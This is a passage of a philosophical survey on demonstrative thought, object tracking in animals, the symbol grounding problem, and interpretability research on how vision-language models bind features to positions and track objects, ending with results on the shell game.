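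Campbell thinks that Evans asks too much even of someone in the same room as the object. He argues that someone who sees a tomato in a mirror, without realizing it is a reflection, can surely still think about the tomato, like the woman who sees a cup in a mirror. Grush replies that Evans requires only the ability to find the object, and that this person would soon discover the mirror if she moved about. Evans says much the same about someone wearing prisms that shift everything to one side. He says she knows which object she means as long as she keeps her eye on it. Grush admits that Evans could also have said that reference fails if the person is unaware of the trick.

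So far the thinker needs only egocentric space, in which things are to the left, straight ahead or within reach. Evans also required her to be able to place the object in public space, which has no centre and in which one thing is a kilometre north of another whoever is looking. His reason connects this demand with the Generality Constraint:

1. To understand a predicate, a person must know what it would be for it to be true of any object of the relevant kind.
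2. She can know this only if she knows what makes one object of that kind distinct from another.
3. What makes one material object distinct from another is its place in public space.
4. So she can understand predicates of material objects only if she can think of those objects as having places in public space.

Similarly, the number three is distinguished from other numbers by its position between two and four. Someone who thought numbers were shapes on paper could not understand what it means for a number to be prime.

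Campbell objects that we learn a predicate such as "flashing" from thoughts like "that light is flashing", not from thoughts about places in public space. Grush answers that learning a predicate is different from understanding it. A teacher may introduce "has mass" by handing a pupil something heavy, but a pupil who applies the predicate only to things she can see has not understood it, because electrons have mass too.

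This is a fair defence of Evans's account of general thought, but it gives less support to his account of demonstrative thought. A traveller who wakes in a strange room, with no idea what town she is in, can surely think "that lamp is on". Evans could reply that she at least understands what it would be to find out where she is. But then her grasp of public space is a background to all her thinking about objects, and does not explain how this thought singles out the lamp. Her ability to home in on the lamp explains that, and many animals have the same ability.

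### From finding the way to having a concept

Evans believed that people have to develop a conception of public space. In a passage that Grush quotes, he calls it "something built up partly on the basis of that special behaviour", meaning the responses we first learn to make to things we perceive. Adrian Cussins tried to explain how this could happen in "The Connectionist Construction of Concepts" (1990). Connectionist AI uses networks of simple units and changes the strength of their connections through learning. The older approach used programs that manipulate symbols. Cussins argued that a symbol in such a program already stands for some object or property, so a theory that starts from symbols can explain how a thinker combines concepts but not how it came to have any. He hoped that connectionist networks could show how concepts develop out of something simpler.

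Cussins modelled thought about objects on the ability to find one's way. Suppose an animal can reach a waterhole only from its burrow, by a fixed series of turns. Its knowledge of the waterhole is inseparable from what it does on that route. If it learns to reach the waterhole from other places, and to go round a fallen tree, its ability depends less on where it starts. An animal that could get from anywhere in its territory to anywhere else would have something like a map, on which the waterhole has its own place. Cussins described this change as a reduction in perspective-dependence, and proposed that thought about objects develops in a similar way.

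The contents at the early stages are nonconceptual, and Cussins specifies them by what the creature can do. He later gave an example from his own experience of riding a motorcycle through London. When a policeman asked him whether he knew how fast he had been going, in a sense he did, because he had been adjusting his speed to the gaps in the traffic. But he did not know his speed as a number of miles per hour that he could have compared with the speed limit.

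Cussins's account makes Evans's requirements more plausible, because it lets a creature approach them by degrees. However, if Heck is right about maps, even a perfect map lacks the structure of a thought. An animal that could reach the waterhole from anywhere would no longer be limited to its own point of view, but Cussins would still have to explain how it came to think that the waterhole might be dry.

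The early contents are also hard to describe, because any words we choose express our own concepts. Ron Chrisley proposed using robots to specify them. In a 2007 paper, he and Joel Parthemore described how a theorist might use the states and abilities of a robot that moves and sees to generate pictures that specify what a visual experience represents. The robot then does the job that a clause beginning with "that" does in a report of someone's belief. Chrisley and Parthemore used the robot as a model of an organism that might have experience, without assuming that the robot had any, so the method's success would not show that the robot's states were about anything for the robot.

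### Creatures without language

Animals can show which of these abilities occur without language. Danón (2022), in *Conceptual recombination and stimulus-independence in non-human animals*, uses "concept" in a generous sense and develops a distinction of Elisabeth Camp's into four grades of recombination:

- Some animals combine concepts only to represent what they currently perceive. Avocets and stilts with eggs attack gulls, which eat eggs, more fiercely than those with chicks do. Birds with chicks are fiercer towards herons, which eat chicks.
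- Others can represent distant things, but only when a sign prompts them. Honeybees that follow another bee's waggle dance learn the direction and distance of food they have not seen.
- Others need no prompt, but stay within what they have already experienced. Chimpanzees in the Goualougo Triangle arrive at termite nests already carrying one stick for piercing the ground and another for fishing out termites.
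- The most flexible thinkers can also form combinations that nothing in their experience has matched.

Carruthers (2012) argues in *Invertebrate concepts confront the generality constraint (and win)* that the well-motivated versions of Evans's constraint even support the view that invertebrates have concepts. But most of these examples concern kinds of thing, such as gulls, food and sticks. An avocet could behave as it does without thinking of any gull as the one that came yesterday. Grush imagines scouts from a bee colony choosing a hollow log, which experimenters replace with a similar one before the colony moves in. We would naturally say that the bees wanted the original log, but perhaps only because that log was the source of their information.

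The ability to recognise individuals is a more promising candidate, and Evans thought that most organisms can recognise at least their parents or offspring. But this ability does not show that an animal thinks about an individual who is absent. Hoerl (2024), in *Singular thought without temporal representation?*, borrows an example from Stanley Munsat. When Munsat wonders on his way to the kennel whether his dog *will* remember him, he is wondering whether it will recognise him. If his wife writes that the dog *does* remember him and waits for him every night, she implies that the dog has been thinking about him.

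John McDowell, who edited Evans's book, suggested that thinking of an absent thing from memory involves placing it in one's own past. Many animals may be unable to think about the past, but Hoerl argues that they might not need to. A dog that buries a bone could come to believe that there is a bone under the tree and keep that belief until something changes it. Hoerl and Teresa McCormack call this temporal updating. The dog has a model of how things are now, which may include things it cannot see, and new information replaces the old without leaving a record that things were once different. A jumping spider may need a similar model. Schwarz notes that it often loses sight of its prey while taking a roundabout route to it, which is awkward for Burge if perception is the only way a spider can represent anything.

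Hoerl's main evidence comes from ravens. In 2017 Can Kabadayi and Mathias Osvath taught ravens to open a box of food with a stone. The next day they showed the birds the box with food inside but no stone to open it, then took the box away. An hour later, in another place, they offered each raven the stone and three useless objects. The ravens chose the stone on the first trial and kept choosing it even when they could have had a smaller piece of food immediately. Hoerl thinks they may have had the absent box in mind, though other researchers suspect the birds had merely come to associate the stone with a reward. Jonathan Redshaw and colleagues suggested destroying the box in front of the ravens to see whether they would still want the stone.

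If the ravens then lost interest, that would be good evidence that they had been thinking about something out of sight. But they might still have been thinking only that there was a box of that kind to open. To find out whether they could think of one particular box, the experimenters would need to put two identical boxes in different places, each with its own tool, and destroy one while the ravens watched. A raven that gave up only the tool for the destroyed box would be distinguishing two boxes that look alike, with neither in view.

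## The symbol grounding problem and whether sensors solve it

A computer can easily do something that a raven might not be able to do. A warehouse program can store two identical boxes as BOX-1 and BOX-2 and record that only BOX-1 is empty, even if neither box is near the computer. It can also combine any of its names with any of its predicates, as Evans's Generality Constraint requires. Yet the program would run exactly the same way if "BOX-1" stood for a hospital bed, or for nothing. "BOX-1" stands for a box because the warehouse staff use it that way. The symbol grounding problem is the question of how a system's symbols could be about the world independently of how people interpret them.

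One obvious remedy is to give the computer a camera, so that the box itself affects the symbol. Philosophers and AI researchers have argued since 1980 about whether that would be enough.

### The Chinese dictionary

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad gave the problem its best-known formulation in 1990. He imagines someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written only in Chinese. Every definition she looks up leads only to more characters. If she already speaks another language, she might eventually succeed by drawing on what she knows about languages and the world, as scholars have done in deciphering ancient scripts. Harnad thinks it would be impossible if Chinese were her first language and she had only the dictionary, and that a purely symbolic model of the mind is in the same position.

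The programs he had in mind apply explicit rules to symbols according to their shapes, regardless of what they stand for. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, give the example of SHRDLU, which Terry Winograd developed at MIT in 1968. SHRDLU could obey typed commands such as "Pick up a big red block" and answer questions about where things were. But the blocks were simulated, and Winograd had written the rules that matched "red" and "block" to features of the simulation.

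Harnad's solution was to build the symbols up from the senses, using two kinds of representation that are not symbols:

1. An iconic representation is a copy of the pattern that an object produces on the sense organs. By comparing icons, a system can tell two horses apart, or judge how alike they look, without knowing what they are.
2. A categorical representation keeps only those features of the icon that reliably distinguish horses from things the system might confuse with horses.
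3. The symbol "horse" is the name of the category that the categorical representation detects.
4. Other symbols get their meaning by combination. If "horse" and "stripes" are grounded in this way, then "zebra" can mean "horse with stripes", and someone who has never seen a zebra could recognise one.

To find the right features, Harnad proposed a neural network that receives icons, guesses their names and learns from corrections. Networks that classify photographs now do this routinely, so the mechanism he needed exists. It can identify something as a horse, but it doesn't provide a way to keep track of one horse among several that look alike, which is what object files are supposed to do. So Harnad's theory wouldn't explain demonstratives even if it worked perfectly for nouns.

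In *Category Learning, Turing Testing, LLMs & Symbol Grounding*, Harnad (2025) also thinks that seeing is not enough for grounding. He distinguishes two kinds of machine. The first converses so much like a person that nobody can tell the difference, and he puts large language models in this group. The second is a robot that also matches people in what it can do with the things it talks about. He holds that grounding requires the robot's abilities, including the ability to act.

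### A camera in the Chinese room

Harnad's dictionary example builds on a thought experiment that the philosopher John Searle published in 1980. Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined himself in a room with a rule book in English for matching Chinese characters with other Chinese characters. People outside pass in questions in Chinese, and he uses the rules to pass back answers that a native speaker might have given. He does everything a computer would do if it ran the rules as a program, but he doesn't understand the questions or the answers.

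According to the "robot reply", the program would understand if it controlled a robot that could see and move. *Symbol Grounding in Computational Systems* (Müller 2009) reports Searle's verdict that such sensors supply "just more Chinese". In Searle's altered story, some of the characters he receives come from a television camera and some of those he passes out move the robot's arms and legs, but nobody has told him so. He still matches shapes with shapes, and cannot find out that a particular string of characters means there is a cup in front of the camera.

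Searle's argument shows only that the man in the room doesn't learn what the characters are about. The man is just one part of the robot, so the robot might still learn this. A woman can see a grey thing on the table even though no cell in her optic nerve knows that it is helping her to see it. Müller accepts that Searle's conclusion about the whole system does not follow, but thinks that Searle's opponents still have to explain how the system could understand when the part that handles the symbols does not.

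Searle also observed that anyone who makes the robot reply gives up the claim he was attacking, that the right program is enough for understanding, because they add that the system must have the right causal relations with the world. Anyone who wants to explain reference by a causal link can readily accept this. Symbol grounding also requires less than understanding. As Coelho Mollo and Millière point out, Harnad wanted to know how symbols inside a system could have meaning of their own, whether or not the system understands anything.

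### Links from one representation to another

In 1993, the psychologist Mark Bickhard made a more general objection to a mistake he called encodingism. In Morse code, three dots can stand for the letter S because the people who use the code already know the letter and have agreed on the signal. A code can pass on content that somebody already has, but it cannot be the original source of that content. Bickhard thought that most theories of perception make this mistake when they treat a state of the eye or brain as a code for whatever it corresponds to in the world. Someone would have to know both the state and the thing to know that one stood for the other. His own theory starts from action. A system that anticipates what will happen if it reaches forward can discover that it was wrong, without anyone else comparing its inner state with the world.

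Raftopoulos and Müller used the charge against Campbell's early work because it treated reference as a problem of relating concepts to the images of conscious experience, which are also representations.

Coelho Mollo and Millière raise a closely related objection to Harnad. They distinguish referential grounding, which is whatever connects an internal state to the thing in the world it is about, such as a dog, from sensorimotor grounding, which connects a word or concept to sensory or motor representations in the same system. A person's concept of football, for example, may be tied to memories of kicking, of the look of a pitch and of the sound of a ball being struck. On their reading, Harnad offered sensorimotor grounding as a solution to a problem about referential grounding. Someone who links "dog" to a stored image of a dog still has to explain what makes the image about dogs. The published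 version of their paper, *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026), concludes that only referential grounding is essential to solving the problem.

Suppose a network receives years of recordings from a robot's camera, microphones and joints, and learns to predict each moment from the ones before. It might connect the word "dog" on the soundtrack with barking, a brown shape low in the picture and the pull of a lead. That would be rich sensorimotor grounding, but all these connections link parts of the recording to each other, and the network's predictions would be just as good if the whole recording had been faked. In a 2026 post about their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière say that a model given pixels needs the right learning history before it can represent more than patterns of pixels. They think training can sometimes supply such a history, even for a model trained only on text.

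The objection is slightly unfair to Harnad. He did say what connects icons and categorical representations with horses: a causal link from the horse to the senses, together with the changes left by the system's past dealings with horses. His mistake was to think that this raised no further problem. The imaginary network also has a causal link to dogs, because a real dog caused the recording. But we have no reason to say that the network's state is about the dog rather than the brown shape in the picture. This is the distal cause problem again, and a camera doesn't solve it because it only adds another stage to the causal chain.

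Sensorimotor grounding may still matter for other reasons. In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues compared language models with people on about 4,442 words. The human ratings came from surveys of 829 and 3,500 people, who rated, for example, how strongly they associated a word with hearing or with moving a hand. The models agreed with people best on features unrelated to the senses or movement, less well on sensory features, and worst on movement features. Models that had also learned from images did better on the visual features. Newer models have come closer to human ratings, so the gap may not last. But the comparison only measures how similar a model's representation of "thunder" is to ours, and two thinkers don't need similar representations to think about the same thing. Someone deaf from birth can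 think about thunder, even if their idea of it is very different from a hearing person's.

### Müller's dilemma

Vincent Müller, who defended nonconceptual demonstrative reference with Raftopoulos, later argued that no purely computational system could solve the problem. His target is computationalism, the view that the mind is a digital computer and that running the right program is enough for having mental states. The argument in his 2009 paper goes roughly as follows:

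1. A computational mind works either on symbols that already have meaning for it or on symbols that have none.
2. If its symbols already have meaning, its thinking cannot explain how they got it, because it could not think until they had it.
3. If its symbols have no meaning, it has no desires, interests or intentions either, until some of them acquire meaning.
4. But a symbol can acquire meaning only in a system that has such states already.
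5. So a computational mind must have meaningful symbols built in from the start.

Some philosophers would reject the idea of computing with meaningless symbols. John Haugeland, for instance, held that we can make sense of a machine running a program only if its processor responds to the instructions as meaningful. Müller replies that a computer behaves in accordance with rules, like a vending machine that takes coins and releases a can, but does not follow them in the way a person does. The same arrangement of switches can perform a step in logic or part of an addition, depending on how we describe it. When a washing machine displays "End", the word means something only to the owner.

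The argument depends most on its fourth step, which Müller supports with the example of the word "gold". Each use of the word has many causes, including jewellers' shops, chemistry textbooks and pieces of fake gold, and the causal relations alone don't single out the metal as what the word refers to. He follows Hilary Putnam, who came to think that the causal account must include the speaker's desire to refer to that metal by that word. This puts a computer in a worse position than Searle in his room, since Searle at least understands his English instructions, knows that Chinese is a language, and wants to learn it. Müller suggests that desire may be what people have and computers lack.

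That is a reasonable account of how adults use the word "gold", but not of every state that refers to something. If teleosemantics is even partly right, a history of selection or learning can determine what a state refers to without a prior desire to refer, as it does for the frog. The argument may also prove too much. Brain cells don't want anything, and at some point in evolution there were only cells, so if the fourth step held for every physical system, nobody would ever have thought about gold. Müller can answer that animals are not *merely* computational, and he allows that a hybrid of computational and other processes might acquire meaning. But a robot is not merely a program either, since it has a body and a history, and his argument doesn't show that these couldn't give its states meaning.

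Müller's list of processes that a meaningless computation may not use creates a problem for his earlier work. The list includes attention, object tracking and object files, because he now counts them as involving meaning. In 2002, Raftopoulos and Müller had described grounding as a causal process that presupposes no concepts, and had said that attention and object files carry it out. If an object file already has meaning, their account explains how a concept becomes connected with a thing through a nonconceptual state, but not how that state became connected with the thing. If an object file is instead a plain causal mechanism, a computer could have one, as Pylyshyn's comparison of a visual index to a pointer in a program suggests. In that case, the 2009 argument no longer supports the claim that grounding needs mental states.

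The two positions are compatible if object files have nonconceptual content from the start. Raftopoulos and Müller claimed only that grounding needs no prior *concepts*, and human vision could have gotten its content from evolution. On this reading, their account avoids the dilemma, but only by leaving the hardest part of the grounding problem to another theory.

### Robots that invent words

In 2005 Mariarosaria Taddeo and Luciano Floridi reviewed fifteen years of attempts to solve the symbol grounding problem and objected that the designers had kept supplying the meaning themselves. They proposed a test called the zero semantic commitment condition. Müller (2015), in *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?*, quotes its three parts from a later book by Floridi. The system may not have any meaning built in, and it may not receive any from an outside source that already has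 it, but it may use whatever other capacities and resources it has.

Several well-known robots fail to ground symbols without being given meaning from outside. Kismet, a robot head designed for social interaction, had built-in preferences that ranked some data above others. Angelo Cangelosi and Thomas Riga's simulated robots learned from a teacher who already knew the words. Taddeo and Floridi's own proposal starts with a simple machine that, for example, follows a wall because its sensors control its wheels. The internal state that goes with an action is the "proto-meaning" of a symbol, and a second part of the machine attaches symbols to such states. They say the purpose of the action plays no role, so it doesn't introduce any meaning.

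Müller thinks this proposal cannot succeed on its own terms. A meaningful symbol can be used wrongly, but nothing counts as wrong for a machine without goals. If the wall-follower has a goal, somebody built it in, which the condition forbids. If it has no goal, it is like a sunflower turning to the sun, which Floridi agrees involves no meaning. Müller concludes that the condition is too strong, and he seems to be right. The condition would also rule out an infant whose visual system evolved to follow whole, connected objects. It is still a useful warning about systems in which the designer has already decided what each symbol refers to.

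Luc Steels, a Belgian AI researcher, announced in the title of a 2008 chapter that the symbol grounding problem had been solved. His evidence came from robots that developed vocabularies by playing language games. In a typical guessing game, two robots with cameras look at the same scene, which contains several coloured shapes:

1. The robot acting as speaker chooses one of the shapes.
2. It looks for a category, such as a range of colours, that fits this shape and none of the others. If it has no such category, it forms one.
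3. It utters the word it associates most strongly with that category, or makes one up.
4. The other robot applies the category it associates with the word, and points to the shape it has picked out.
5. If this is the right shape, both robots strengthen their associations. If not, the speaker points to the one it meant, and both adjust.

After many games, a population of robots comes to share a set of words and roughly the same categories, though nobody gave them either. This answers Harnad better than a camera alone does, because a robot that applies a word to the wrong shape gets corrected. Steels stressed that the robots moved and behaved without human intervention once an experiment had begun.

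Müller admits that the robots have everything it is fashionable to ask for, and wonders whether this is "pretty much" what he and Raftopoulos had demanded for human beings. But he thinks Searle would be unmoved, since the robots are still computers with sensors attached. He also asks for whom a successful game is a success. The programmers decided that the robots should agree on words, and a robot loses nothing if they don't. Müller says that Steels has modelled part of what language does, but that "a model of lactation does not produce milk". Ezequiel Di Paolo and colleagues make a similar point by comparing robots with living things, which have to keep themselves alive and so have something at stake.

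The comparison with milk partly begs the question. A model of a calculation does produce an answer, and it is not obvious that reference is more like milk than like arithmetic. The objection about success is better, although frogs did not choose their goals either, which came from evolution. The game is also limited as an account of demonstratives, because the robots' words stand for categories. A word picks out one shape only because the others in view do not fit it, so the game would fail with two matching red squares. When a robot points to correct its partner, the pointing does what "that" would do. But the robots can already separate and point to individual shapes, and the game explains only how they learn words for them.

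Müller ends by dividing the problem in two, following David Chalmers's distinction between the hard and easy problems of consciousness. The easy problem is to explain and reproduce in machines the behaviour that meaning makes possible. The hard problem is to explain how anything physical gives rise to meaning, which Müller believes involves conscious experience. He recommends working on the easy one. This division leaves out the question of whether a robot's state is about the box in front of it, and would be mistaken if the box were empty. That question concerns more than the robot's behaviour, but on theories such as Neander's or Dickie's, the answer doesn't depend on experience.

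### Thinking without senses

Everyone so far has assumed that symbols need some connection with the world, but they disagree about what kind. Critics of language models often assume this too. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, discuss Emily Bender and Alexander Koller's thought experiment about an octopus that taps an undersea cable between two stranded people. It learns the patterns in their messages well enough to impersonate one of them. When the other is attacked by a bear and asks what to do with some sticks, the octopus has nothing useful to say because it has never encountered such things. Current language models would give sensible advice about the bear, which counts against the prediction about behaviour but doesn't settle whether the model's word "bear" is about bears.

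Chalmers (2024), in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, rejects the general claim that thinking requires sensing, which he traces to Aristotle's remark that the soul "never thinks without an image". He argues that there could be pure thinkers, beings who think but have no senses. Such a being might work through proofs about prime numbers, notice a mistake, and wonder whether it was the only mind in existence. If such a being is possible, a language model's lack of senses does not show that it cannot think. Avicenna described a similar case in the eleventh century. He imagined a man created in mid-air, unable to see or feel even his own limbs, and held that the man would still know that he existed.

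The better objection to a pure thinker concerns what it could think *about*, not whether we can imagine one using concepts we acquired through our senses. A cup, unlike a number, seems to have to affect us before we can think about it. Strawson pointed out in *Individuals* that however detailed a general description is, a distant part of the universe might contain an exact duplicate of everything it describes. A person can rule out the duplicate by tying her description to things she perceives, as in "the cup on *this* table". A pure thinker could describe a cup, a kitchen and a planet in general terms, but if two planets fit the description, nothing would make its thought be about one cup rather than the other.

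Chalmers can accept this, since he needs only the conclusion that *some* thought is possible without senses. A language model is also less isolated than a pure thinker, because people who had seen cups wrote the text it learned from. Human beings often depend on others in a similar way. A friend on the telephone to the woman in the kitchen can wonder whether the grey thing on her table is a mouse, and his thought is about that very thing, but he relies on her to have picked it out. If the line went dead and the thing ran behind the kettle, only she could go on thinking "that is moving".

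## How artificial systems single out objects in what they see

Someone who sees a grey thing run behind a kettle can go on thinking "that is moving" only if they have kept track of it. AI researchers were trying to give programs a similar ability long before neural networks could recognise everyday objects.

In 1987 Philip Agre and David Chapman presented Pengi, a program that played a video game in which a penguin kicks blocks of ice at the bees that chase it. Pengi represented objects by their current roles, such as "the bee I am chasing" or "the block I am kicking". A conventional program of the time would have given each bee a name, such as BEE-34, and stored facts under that name. Because Pengi used roles instead, a rule about the bee it was chasing worked for any bee in that role. But Pengi kept no record of whether this was the same bee it had chased a minute earlier. It also got the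 bees' positions from the game's own data, so it didn't have to find them in an image.

Around 2000, Silvia Coradeschi and Alessandro Saffiotti gave the name "perceptual anchoring" to the problem of creating and maintaining a link between a robot's symbol for an object and the sensor data that come from that object. Suppose a planning program directs a robot to fetch CUP-22, which it describes as red. The robot's camera finds a region whose hue falls within the range engineers have assigned to "red". The robot creates an anchor, a record containing the symbol, the latest sensor reading and an estimate of the cup's position and other properties. While the cup is in view, the robot updates the anchor from each new image. If the cup leaves view, the robot predicts where it should be and searches there for something that fits the recorded properties.

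An anchor is much like an object file with a name attached. The robot needs a description to find the cup, but can then use the anchor to track it. However, the engineers choose the symbols and decide which hues count as red, so Taddeo and Floridi's complaint that designers supply the meaning applies here too.

### Patches, vectors and attention

Nobody writes such rules for a vision-language model, a neural network that takes images and text as input and produces text. Pantazopoulos and Özyiğit (2025), in *Towards Understanding Visual Grounding in Vision-Language Models*, describe the usual design:

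1. A vision encoder cuts the image into a grid of square patches, for example 14 or 16 pixels on a side.
2. The encoder turns each patch into a vector, which is a long list of numbers.
3. A connector converts these vectors into the form that the language model uses for words.
4. The language model processes the image vectors together with the user's question and produces an answer.

Many earlier systems used a separate detector to propose objects, and the model only had to choose among them. That made it easy to keep objects apart, but the detectors could find only the kinds of object their designers had listed. The newer design removes this limit but doesn't give each object its own vector. A small image might become a 12 by 12 grid of vectors, with a red square spread over four of them. If the image also contains a blue circle, the model has the same binding problem as human vision.

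Vectors exchange information by an operation called attention. From each vector, the network computes a query, a key and a value. If *q*ᵢ is the query of vector *i*, *k*ⱼ and *v*ⱼ are the key and value of vector *j*, and *d* is the length of a key, then:

- the weight of *j* for *i* is *w*ᵢⱼ = exp(*q*ᵢ·*k*ⱼ/√*d*) / Σₘ exp(*q*ᵢ·*k*ₘ/√*d*)
- the information that *i* receives is Σⱼ *w*ᵢⱼ*v*ⱼ

Vector *i* receives information from each vector's value, and it receives most from the vectors whose keys best match its query. A network has many layers, and each layer contains several attention heads, which are copies of this operation with different learned queries, keys and values.

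Attention in a transformer differs from what psychologists call attention. A person who attends to one conversation at a party misses much of the others, and can usually report what she is attending to. A transformer computes weights for all its vectors, and one head can give a high weight to a cup while another gives a high weight to the background. The weights for a given vector in one head add up to one, so increasing one leaves less for the others, but the network as a whole has no shared resource that limits it in this way. A high weight on a patch that shows a cup is therefore not evidence that the model is attending to the cup in Campbell's sense.

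### Position first, colour afterwards

Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025), in *Visual symbolic mechanisms*, investigated how one such model, Qwen2-VL-7B, keeps each object's features together (this is Declan Campbell, not the philosopher John Campbell). They gave it images of six coloured shapes with a caption that described five of them, so the model had to describe the sixth. They examined the vector at the last word of the caption, layer by layer. The vectors fell into groups according to the sixth object's position around layers 19 and 20, and according to its colour and shape in layers 23 to 27. The model seemed to locate the object first and then retrieve its features.

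Information can be present in a network without affecting its answers, so Assouel and colleagues tested whether the model used these codes. Suppose an image shows a red square on the left and a blue circle on the right, with the caption "This is an image with a red square and a". The model should continue with "blue", even if the two objects swap places. The researchers copied the output of particular attention heads from the run with the swapped image into the original run. If those heads carried the colour, the answer would still be "blue". If they carried the position, "left", the model would retrieve the colour of the object on the left of the original image and answer "red". Copying from heads mostly in layers 18 to 21 made the model more likely to answer "red". A similar test showed that heads in layers 21 to 27 carried the colour.

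In their most direct test, they changed the position codes themselves. The model had to complete the sentence "In this image, the color of the [shape] is". The images contained four objects, but the procedure is easier to follow with a red square on the left and a blue circle on the right:

1. Over many images, compute the average difference between the keys of patches on the right and the keys of patches on the left. The colours and shapes vary from image to image and so average out, leaving a vector *D* that represents only the difference in position.
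2. Add *D* to the keys of the square's patches and subtract it from the keys of the circle's patches:
   - *K*′(square) = *K*(square) + *D*
   - *K*′(circle) = *K*(circle) − *D*
3. Leave the values, which carry the colours, unchanged.
4. Ask for the colour of the square.

The model has already computed that the square is on the left, but the label "left" is now on the circle's patches, so the model retrieves their colour and outputs "blue". With the four-object images, this swap had an efficacy of 93 to 99 percent in layers 21 to 28, depending on which two objects the researchers swapped. It was far less effective when they applied it only to earlier layers or to all layers.

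Changing the values of the image patches in layers 5 to 15 also affected the answers. This suggests that the model first uses the word "square" to find a position and then uses the position to find the colour. The position code does not describe the square, but the model needs a description to find the right code. Similarly, the simulated robot of Ballard and colleagues found its block by looking for something green.

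The codes also help explain some of the model's mistakes. With nine objects that all differed in colour and shape, the model described the missing one correctly 99% of the time. When the objects shared features, its accuracy fell to 89%, and its position codes were weaker. The researchers replaced the weak codes with average codes from the easier images, and accuracy rose to 94%. With sixteen objects, the same replacement raised accuracy from 59% to 70%, compared with 79% when the objects all differed. So weak position codes caused about half of the extra errors that occurred when objects shared features. These results come from one model and simple drawings.

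### Where the position codes come from

In *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision–Language Models*, Cui, Prakash and colleagues (2026) tested five models, including Qwen2-VL-7B, and traced the codes to two sources. They trained a probe, a simple classifier, to tell from the vision encoder's output whether a patch belonged to the first, second or third object in a row. The probe was almost always right on new images. It also assigned positions to the empty background patches above and below each object, dividing the picture into strips.

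The researchers then swapped the position information of the left and right objects. The answer changed reliably when they swapped it across the whole strips containing the objects, but not when they swapped only the patches that showed the objects. The vision encoder therefore spreads an object's position code beyond the object itself, over the part of the picture where the object is.

The language model can partly make up for missing position information from the encoder. When Cui and colleagues removed that information, accuracy dropped sharply but stayed above the 33% expected from guessing. The language model had formed its own position codes in its middle layers, on the patches containing the objects themselves.

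This is hard to reconcile with the earlier experiment, in which Assouel and colleagues changed only the objects' patches and almost always changed the answer. Assouel and colleagues altered only the keys, in late layers and for objects in a grid, whereas Cui and colleagues replaced whole vectors for objects in a row. These differences may explain the conflicting results, but they also make it risky to assume that an object has a single position code.

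The encoder's codes matter for photographs too. Cui and colleagues strengthened them in two smaller models that had to say, for example, whether one object was to the left of another. This corrected 54.5% of Qwen2-VL-2B's errors and 40.2% of Gemma-3-4b's, while random changes corrected 13.1% and 9.6%. The researchers chose the strength separately for each photograph, which probably inflates these figures, but strengthening still helped when they chose the strength using other data.

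### Grouping patches into objects

Before a model can use an object's position, something must determine which patches belong to that object. Tartaglini and Lepori (2026), in *I Walk the Line*, studied this in seven vision transformers, the kind of network that vision-language models use as encoders. Their images contained two identical blobs side by side, which, like the two red squares, differed only in position. A probe used the vectors of two patches to classify them as coming from the same blob or from different ones, with 90 to 99% accuracy depending on the network.

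Human vision tends to treat edges that form a continuous line as parts of one thing, which Gestalt psychologists called the principle of continuity. To test whether the networks did the same, Tartaglini and Lepori rotated the patches or shuffled them within each blob, which broke the outlines but kept the colours and the general location. The probe's best scores fell to between 81 and 87%, far above the 50% expected from guessing. Continuity contributes to the grouping, but nearness and similarity seem to account for much of it.

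They also found attention heads, mostly in the first four layers, that gave more weight to a neighbouring patch when that patch continued an outline. Switching off five of these heads often harmed the probe's performance more on whole blobs than on scrambled ones. They call this result preliminary, and it concerns what a probe can read from the network, not how the network uses that information. The result still closely matches Echeverri's proposal that vision groups smaller elements before there is an object to describe. The networks can distinguish two things that no description of their appearance could tell apart, and nobody programmed them to.

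### Pointing in words

Some vision-language models can also point to a place in an image by writing its coordinates. Asked to count the people in a photograph, Molmo-7B writes a pair of coordinates for each person and then gives the total. In *Binding Visual Features Point by Point*, Haputhanthri, Campbell and colleagues (2026) found that as the model does this, the transformer attention in layer 19 is concentrated on one person at a time, close to the coordinates the model is about to write. When the researchers replaced the attention pattern for one person with the pattern for another, the model tended to write the other person's coordinates.

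The model also kept track of its progress. If the researchers moved its attention forward to a later person, it continued from there and skipped the people in between. If they moved it back to someone it had already counted, it did not start again from that person. Here transformer attention does behave like a person's attention, moving from one object to the next. Molmo's trainers had taught it to write coordinates, but not where to direct its internal attention.

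Haputhanthri and colleagues then trained copies of another model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, to count up to ten objects. One copy gave the total directly, while another pointed to each object and described it before giving the total. Both learned the task. On images with eleven to fifteen objects, the direct version's accuracy dropped to 0% for the larger numbers, but the pointing version still did well. The pointing version also did better on photographs, though both performed poorly on them. Pointing probably helps because the model handles one object at a time, so the features of different objects interfere less. The written coordinates work much like the eye fixations that Ballard and colleagues describe and share their limitation, because each picks out a place at one moment.

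### Places, not things

Assouel and colleagues compare their position codes with Pylyshyn's visual indexes. Both give access to an object's features without describing them, but an index follows its object, while these codes mark places in a still image. If two identical red squares swapped places between one photograph and the next, the code for "left" would apply to the other square.

The codes are closer to Treisman's feature integration theory, which also binds features by location. But a vision encoder computes codes for the whole image at once, whereas attention in Treisman's theory visits one location after another. An object also does not have to capture a position code the way a flash captures an index. In Assouel and colleagues' tasks, the model reaches the code through the words in the caption or question. So the experiments explain how a model can bind features without a separate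 symbol for each object, but not how it could keep track of an object.

### Which cup is the ball under?

To test for tracking, researchers have turned to the shell game, in which someone hides a ball under one of several identical cups and shuffles them. Liu and Lee (2026), in *Can Vision-Language Models Solve the Shell Game?*, made 50 videos of this kind and 50 in which a playing card is turned face down and shuffled with others. Each video had three objects and five swaps. They also made sure that the videos contained enough information. If *d* is the furthest that any object moves between two frames and Δ is the smallest distance between objects, then:

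- 2*d* < Δ

Under this condition, the object closest to where a given object was in the previous frame is always that same object, so a viewer who follows each small movement cannot mistake it for another.

In March 2026, every model that Liu and Lee tested on cup games scored close to the 33% expected from guessing. Most were almost perfect when the cups stayed still but did much worse after a single swap. Google's Gemini-3-Pro wrote plausible lists of swaps, but some of those swaps had never happened. It had scored 80% on an existing set of videos of real cup games, but only 36% once Liu and Lee removed those in which a transparent or distinctive cup gave away the answer, so it had apparently been identifying cups by their looks.

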